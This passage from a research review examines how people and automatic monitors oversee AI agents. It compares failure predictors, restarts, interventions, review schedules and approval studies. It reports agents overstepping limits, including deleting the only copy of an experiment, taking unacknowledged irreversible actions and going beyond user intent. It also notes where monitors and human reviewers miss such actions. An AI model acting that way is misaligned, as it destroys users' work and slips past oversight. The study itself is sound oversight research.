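Scout chooses among attempts that have already run to the end, so it can't stop a bad one before it wastes work or does damage. It picks the attempt it rates most likely to be correct, which doesn't require knowing where the others went wrong. If every attempt rests on the same false assumption, Scout has no good one to choose. Rahman and colleagues present catching errors during a run as a future use.

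### Confidence halfway through a research run

An agent's own uncertainty might give earlier warning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* with five open models on difficult research questions. At every step, the agent stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the words it generated.

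Each signal's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). As with the earlier failure predictors, this is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5.

Halfway through a run, no signal averaged more than 0.60, so each was wrong on at least four in ten such pairs. Even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence jumped to 0.85. Combining several signals didn't help.

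These results may depend on how the question was worded. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next step was to turn up useful information, and an agent can expect a good search result without expecting to reach the right answer. The researchers therefore also asked one model how likely its current path was to lead to the right answer. Those ratings also predicted the outcome only weakly until near the end.

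Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent gives up its current line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won the Nobel Prize, then combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The last search led to the right person, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. An alarm triggered by low confidence would have interrupted the run just before it succeeded.

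The researchers detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which missed about a quarter of them. Even so, 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, contained a switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one model's BrowseComp runs, grouped by task difficulty, confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last switch and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. But those later steps are also closer to the answer, and nobody can know during a run which switch will be the last.

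Path switching is evidence against the view that early choices bind an agent. A web search doesn't change the web, so a bad first search wastes little more than a few steps. Agents switched more often on hard tasks than on easy ones (10.6 times per run against 3.2), so these agents didn't usually fail by sticking to their first search. They may still have kept a wrong belief while changing searches. In the earlier study of failed agent teams, agents typically changed their next action but not the belief that led to it.

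Early mistakes should be harder to recover from in terminal work, because commands change files that later steps use. On Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues found switches in only 50% of runs, and confidence halfway through had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models they tested. They suggest that early confidence is more informative where early actions have lasting effects. This fits the early-commitment account, but differences in task difficulty could produce the same result. AUROC compares runs of different tasks, so an agent's confidence will score above 0.5 if the agent merely recognizes hard tasks. Confidence already had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 a fifth of the way through. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used other signals to compare runs of the same coding task, and found that early predictions were close to guessing.

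GLM-5.1 read partial BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, it did somewhat better than GLM-4.7's own stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.56. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence did better (0.93 against 0.81).

Li and colleagues also compared two existing methods that respond to low confidence. One makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is low, starts it again and tells it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, the second method was more accurate for both models tested and on all three sets of questions.

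### What a restart might gain

Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same Toolathlon task, and proposes a monitor that restarts runs that stray from the usual tools. It would check each run when it is 75% complete and restart the one-third of runs that stray most. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate among the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%.

This is an estimate because Lee didn't restart any runs. Lee fitted a curve relating adherence to success, then used it to predict what would happen if each flagged run had the adherence of the same model's successful runs on that task. Lee calls this assumption conservative, but it seems generous because a restarted run may fail like any other, so its expected adherence is that of an average run.

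Lee's counts allow a rough alternative. The estimate covers only combinations of model and task with mixed results. Of these, 267 succeeded in one of three runs and 248 in two, so their average success rate is (267 + 2 × 248) / (3 × 515), or 49.4%. If restarting a flagged run gave it this average chance of success, the gain would be about 4.5 percentage points, roughly half of Lee's figure.

The proposal would also be hard to carry out. Nobody knows during a run when it is 75% complete, or whether the model could solve the task on another attempt. The monitor would need several earlier successes on the same task to identify the usual tools. 44.9% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

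*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that stops runs that seem likely to fail and passes useful partial work to the next attempt. It uses a monitor trained on software repairs by Qwen3.6-27B. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that the system saves 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens while wrongly stopping 5% of runs that would have succeeded. The monitor makes no decisions during the opening steps because its early predictions are too noisy. It can therefore reduce the tokens wasted after an early mistake, but it isn't designed to catch the mistake as it happens.

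### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A correct alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the result. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, this lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to at most 38.5%. Two other agents lost little or nothing, but neither improved.

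The effect depends on three rates. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it ruins, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only when the agent's failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of otherwise failing runs that intervention rescues and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. In a pilot of 50 household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. These rates put the threshold at 82% and imply a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best method that added a warning gained 2.8 points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed half the time would have lost 22 points.

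Nearly all the harm on the document questions came from interruptions at the first or second step, when the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it. An overseer has to interrupt at about that point to catch early commitments. But these tasks took at most 15 actions, and an agent starting a long programming job rarely has the answer at step 1.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a fuller test for simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the robot and its controlling model every 8 or 10 steps. From each state they examined, they ran the task forward several times, either letting the robot carry on or first making it follow a fixed recovery routine of pausing, releasing any object and backing away. They ran 128,340 continuations in total.

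Whether an alarm comes too late depends on what the overseer can do in response. In one condition, 66 runs failed, and only 14 of them contained a saved state from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. When the robot could also use the recovery routine, 34 of them contained a state with at least an even chance of success. In another condition, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41.

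Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms an overseer can afford when the only response is to stop the robot and start again. If S is the cost saved by stopping a failure early and L is the cost of stopping a run that would have succeeded, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) × D × S / L

where D is the share of failures that the monitor catches.

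In this analysis, one reset counts as much as ten typical successful runs. In 100 runs, about 14 failed, and one monitor caught about 12 of those. Each catch saved running time equivalent to 0.09 of a reset, so the catches saved about 1.1 resets in all. Each false alarm lost the equivalent of 1.24 resets, so to break even the monitor had to keep its false-alarm rate to 1.01%, or less than one of the 86 good runs. Its actual rate was 7.25%, or about six false alarms, which lost the equivalent of nearly eight resets. Even a detector that stopped every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

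No real monitor clearly beat leaving the robot alone in the two main conditions, although most of them passed the usual tests of detection and timing. In conditions where the robot failed more often, one monitor reduced losses in three of six tests. The usual tests were also easy to pass because every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a rule that only counted steps achieved a perfect AUROC of 1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that failing runs of language-model agents also tend to be longer, so monitors for those agents need to be compared with a step-counting rule too.

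Restarting a coding agent is usually much easier than resetting a robot. Suppose half of an agent's runs fail, every run takes 40 steps, restarting takes no extra steps, and alarms come at step 20. Stopping a failing run saves 20 steps. Stopping a good run adds 60, because the next success takes 80 steps on average, while the stopped run needed only 20 more. A monitor that caught 28.8% of failures would then not add steps overall as long as it stopped no more than 9.6% of good runs. A monitor like Zhao and colleagues' might therefore save computing time even though it gives no warning. Restarting doesn't help if the agent never solves the task, and the calculation assumes that a new attempt has the same chance of success and that someone can tell when a run has succeeded.

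Researchers could run the full test on coding agents by saving the computer's state at each alarm and running several copies from that point. They would leave the agent alone in some copies, warn it in others, undo its last few steps in others, and restart the rest. They would need to do the same at randomly chosen steps to learn whether the alarm works better than interrupting at random. The earlier restarts of failed software repairs already provide the results for copies left alone.

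## What to review: steps, plans, irreversible actions or results

Automatic monitors miss most bad commitments, so overseers still have to decide what people or more careful models should read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides developers' oversight into four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing what it produced. According to research reviewed in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), developers rarely watch an agent as it works.

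Researchers who train models to do mathematics faced a similar choice earlier. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each line of working. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar rates of correct answers on school word problems, but that models trained with process supervision less often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that models trained with process supervision were better at picking out correct solutions to harder problems. A reader can check a line of algebra on the page, but whether an agent's command is right may depend on the state of a machine.

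### What each kind of review can show

| Unit of review | What the reviewer sees | Cost | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Each action before it runs | One decision per step | A false belief behind a normal-looking action |
| Plan | The approach and some assumptions | One reading | Premises outside the plan, and errors in carrying it out |
| Irreversible actions | The command that could do lasting harm | A few decisions per run, often none | Reversible errors that still ruin the run |
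| Result | The finished work and its tests | One reading, often a long one | Harm already done, and faults the tests don't cover |

In the website run, a person approving each step would have seen only sensible commands. The plan was sound, and no action was irreversible. A review of the result was the only kind almost certain to expose the fault, but by then the whole site would have been in the wrong place.

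### A small cost model

Suppose an agent makes a serious error at step 7 of a 30-step run, and has to redo everything from step 7 once someone finds it. The expected cost of a review schedule, in minutes, is

C = R + W + M × H

R is the time spent reviewing, and W is the expected number of steps to redo, at one minute each. M is the chance that nobody catches the error before it does lasting harm, and H is the size of that harm in minutes. This example assumes that H is 100 and that the harm comes only when someone uses the faulty result. The review times and detection rates below are guesses to illustrate the model.

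| Schedule | R | Chance of catching the error | W | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 15 | 30% at step 7, none later | 17.1 | 0.70 | 102 |
| Plan | 5 | 50% | 12.0 | 0.50 | 67 |
| Steps 10, 20 and 30 | 15 | 50% each time | 11.5 | 0.125 | 39 |
| End only | 10 | 60% | 24.0 | 0.40 | 74 |
| No review | 0 | 0% | 24.0 | 1.00 | 124 |

The step reviewer has only one real chance to catch the error, because later steps look normal to anyone who accepts it. With three checkpoints, the reviewer catches the error at step 10 half the time, after four wasted steps. A quarter of the time, the error lasts until step 20 and wastes 14 steps. In the remaining quarter, it wastes all 24. So W is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 14 + 0.25 × 24 = 11.5.

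Checking in every ten steps is close to current practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, led to about ten actions on average. Wang and colleagues, who traced the faults in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

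Checkpoints win here, but other assumptions change the ranking:

| Assumption changed | Every step | Plan | Three checkpoints | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 67 | 39 | 74 |
| The false premise arises after plan approval | 102 | 129 | 39 | 74 |
| A reviewer who misses the error once always misses it | 102 | 67 | 79 | 74 |
| The lasting harm happens at step 9 | 102 | 67 | 127 | 134 |
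| Harm at step 9, and premise arises after approval | 102 | 129 | 127 | 134 |
| There is no lasting harm | 32 | 17 | 27 | 34 |
| Only one run in ten contains the error | 24 | 11 | 17 | 16 |

The advantage of checkpoints depends on each one being a fresh chance to find the error. Wang and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of two checks both missing an error is the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. Two reviewers who read the same log will often miss the same thing. In the extreme case, where later checkpoints miss everything the first one missed, they only add work, and plan review becomes the most efficient option.

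Plan review is also better when errors are rare, because reviews take place on every run, even those without an error. With the original numbers, it beats checkpoints if fewer than about 26% of runs contain such an error. Below about 8%, not reviewing at all is best.

Reviewing every step is the best option only when the harm occurs early and the plan showed no sign of it. If the harm occurs at the end, a step reviewer would need an 81% chance of spotting the error at step 7 to do as well as three checkpoints. If the harm comes from one recognizable action at step 9, a single two-minute check on that action may be enough. If that check has a 60% chance of stopping the harm, the total is 66 minutes (2 + 24 + 40), even if the agent has to redo all 24 steps.

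### How well people review plans

In the model, the reviewer spends five minutes on a plan and catches half the errors. Of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

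Users still seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve an action. In the sessions behind the ten-action average, people made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. However, a rejection shows only that the user wanted something different, not that they had found an error. In another coding system that Felder and colleagues cite, engineers approved 82% of plans.

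*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on whether plan review helps. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it carried out the plan, some could do both and some neither.

| Share of correct results | Neither | Edit the plan | Correct the execution | Both |
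|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: flawed plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Task 4: good plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Task 6: good plan, faulty execution | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In task 1, the plan put two actions into one step, and the agent left out one transaction. Editing the plan helped a little, but most people still didn't fix the problem. The plan in task 4 had nothing to fix, and editing it made the results worse. People were also poor at recognizing bad plans. In the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group had a level of trust that matched the plan's quality.

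Task 6 is the clearest case where even careful plan review fails. The plan was correct, but while carrying it out the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correcting the execution helped, though more than three-quarters of the participants who did this still ended with a wrong result. Being involved in both planning and execution also increased participants' mental load. The participants were paid crowdworkers using an older agent, so professionals reviewing plans in their own field may do better.

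A plan can also depend on facts that appear nowhere in it. One of the practitioners described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its wiki. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". Even a good plan doesn't guarantee a successful run. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs by coding agents, in which good plans helped, poor ones led to worse results than no plan, and agents often departed from the plan they had been given.

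Waypoint, a planning tool, lets developers challenge individual assumptions and add tests the finished work must pass. In a comparison with ordinary plan modes, 16 developers made more comments about how the software should behave and how to verify it when using Waypoint. They felt more in control, but their reviews took longer. This is evidence of more careful review, which may or may not lead to better software.

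Reviewing again when the run changes is one way to deal with premises that arise after approval. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent must resolve important ambiguities before starting work that depends on them. A tool failure or a material change to the work triggers another review before the agent reports back. A separate review of the results takes place after the agent executes any plan or, by default, after ten tool calls or five minutes of work.

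### Approving one action after another

Step-by-step approval fails partly because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and the company's later figure was 97%. A high rate could just mean that the agent usually proposes safe commands, so Anthropic also tested whether people were paying attention. It showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command per session among the approval requests, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

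If the chance of catching the error in the cost model were 13.6%, the total would be 122 minutes with every step reviewed, almost the same as with no review. At 5%, it would be 133 minutes, which is worse than with no review. A false premise is probably even harder to notice than a dangerous command. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

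People who use agents a lot move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is everything the agent does before it next stops), compared with 5% for new users.

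This looks more like a change of method than a loss of interest. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is the help an agent with a false premise needs. But the user first has to notice a problem, which would have been hard in the website run. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it, but an agent can't ask about an assumption it doesn't know it has made.

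### Why some single actions still need a check

A plan reviewer can't foresee every command, and one late command can do more damage than everything before it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman and colleagues audited their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including runs that had passed their tests. They found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of these cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible.

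One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation, but the run still counted as solved. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent's context was filling up and it deleted files or freed resources to keep going. A reviewer who checked only the original plan and the final tests would have missed them.

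The count is uncertain because two language models made the judgments, and they disagreed most on this question. Even so, 65 such actions in 2,518 runs means that at most 2.6% of runs contained one, which is a reason to check dangerous actions rather than every action.

Such checks need not add much work because irreversible actions are rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, four 30-step runs would contain about one irreversible action on average. The estimate relies on a model's classification of each action, and some agents will have a far higher rate than others.

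These actions are hard to recognize beforehand. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the audit, so a list of forbidden commands isn't enough. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the possible impact. It suggests logging ordinary navigation and checking it later, but requiring a preview or explicit approval for payments, deletions and permission changes.

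Claude Code's auto mode allows two kinds of action without review: those that only read information, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can reverse. A language model checks the rest. In Anthropic's tests, this check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

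A check like this can stop an early false belief from doing lasting harm. In one example, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, even though it could have been someone else's. But the check wouldn't have helped in the website run, because it lets ordinary file edits through. It also hides the agent's reasoning and command output from the checker, so the checker can't compare the agent's beliefs with the evidence.

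### Whether a final review catches what is left

Reviewing only the result works well when the fault is obvious and nothing irreversible has happened. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the fault is hidden by asking 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

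Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With a detection rate of 39%, the end-only schedule in the cost model would take 95 minutes instead of 74.

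A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of this drop is very uncertain, because those 11 tasks came from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The drop fits the data on approval requests, where attention also fell as uneventful work went on.

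People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it. They fixed 51% of defects in the second half of the study, after seeing how their first three solutions did, up from 28% in the first half. Reviewers may therefore improve if they learn the true outcomes of their past reviews.

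In software, the final reviewer usually reads the changed lines. *Beyond the 'Diff'* points out that these show what the agent did but not why. In the paper's cache example, the agent would note that it queried the database directly for speed, but the reviewer would see only a new import and a query. Reading the agent's reasoning as well would add to a job that already overwhelms reviewers. The paper proposes summarizing the reasoning as a graph but doesn't test whether this helps.

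### Which controls could have reached the faults

Wang and colleagues also asked which controls could have caught the faults in their 95 failed runs. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
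| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

A task contract records the required outcome, the limits on what the agent may do and the evidence needed to show success. In the Alex Turner run, a contract that forbade changes to the user directory could have stopped the agent from renaming its own account. A rule against repeating the same waiting message could have ended the run long before the 81st turn.

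A language model judged these percentages from logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A control "reached" a fault if it could have observed the fault and acted on the affected part of the run, whether or not it would have noticed the fault. Even the best models usually fail to locate the first mistake in a flawed run, so a real judge would probably catch far fewer than 74%. The ranking also depends on what counts as the best control. When the annotator chose the single most direct control for each run, recorded sources came first with 20 runs, the independent judge had 11, and human review had none.

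The cost model assumes that once a reviewer finds an error, the agent can go back and do the work correctly. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared. In most of the runs, a reviewer would have needed to find and correct the wrong instruction or belief before letting the agent continue.
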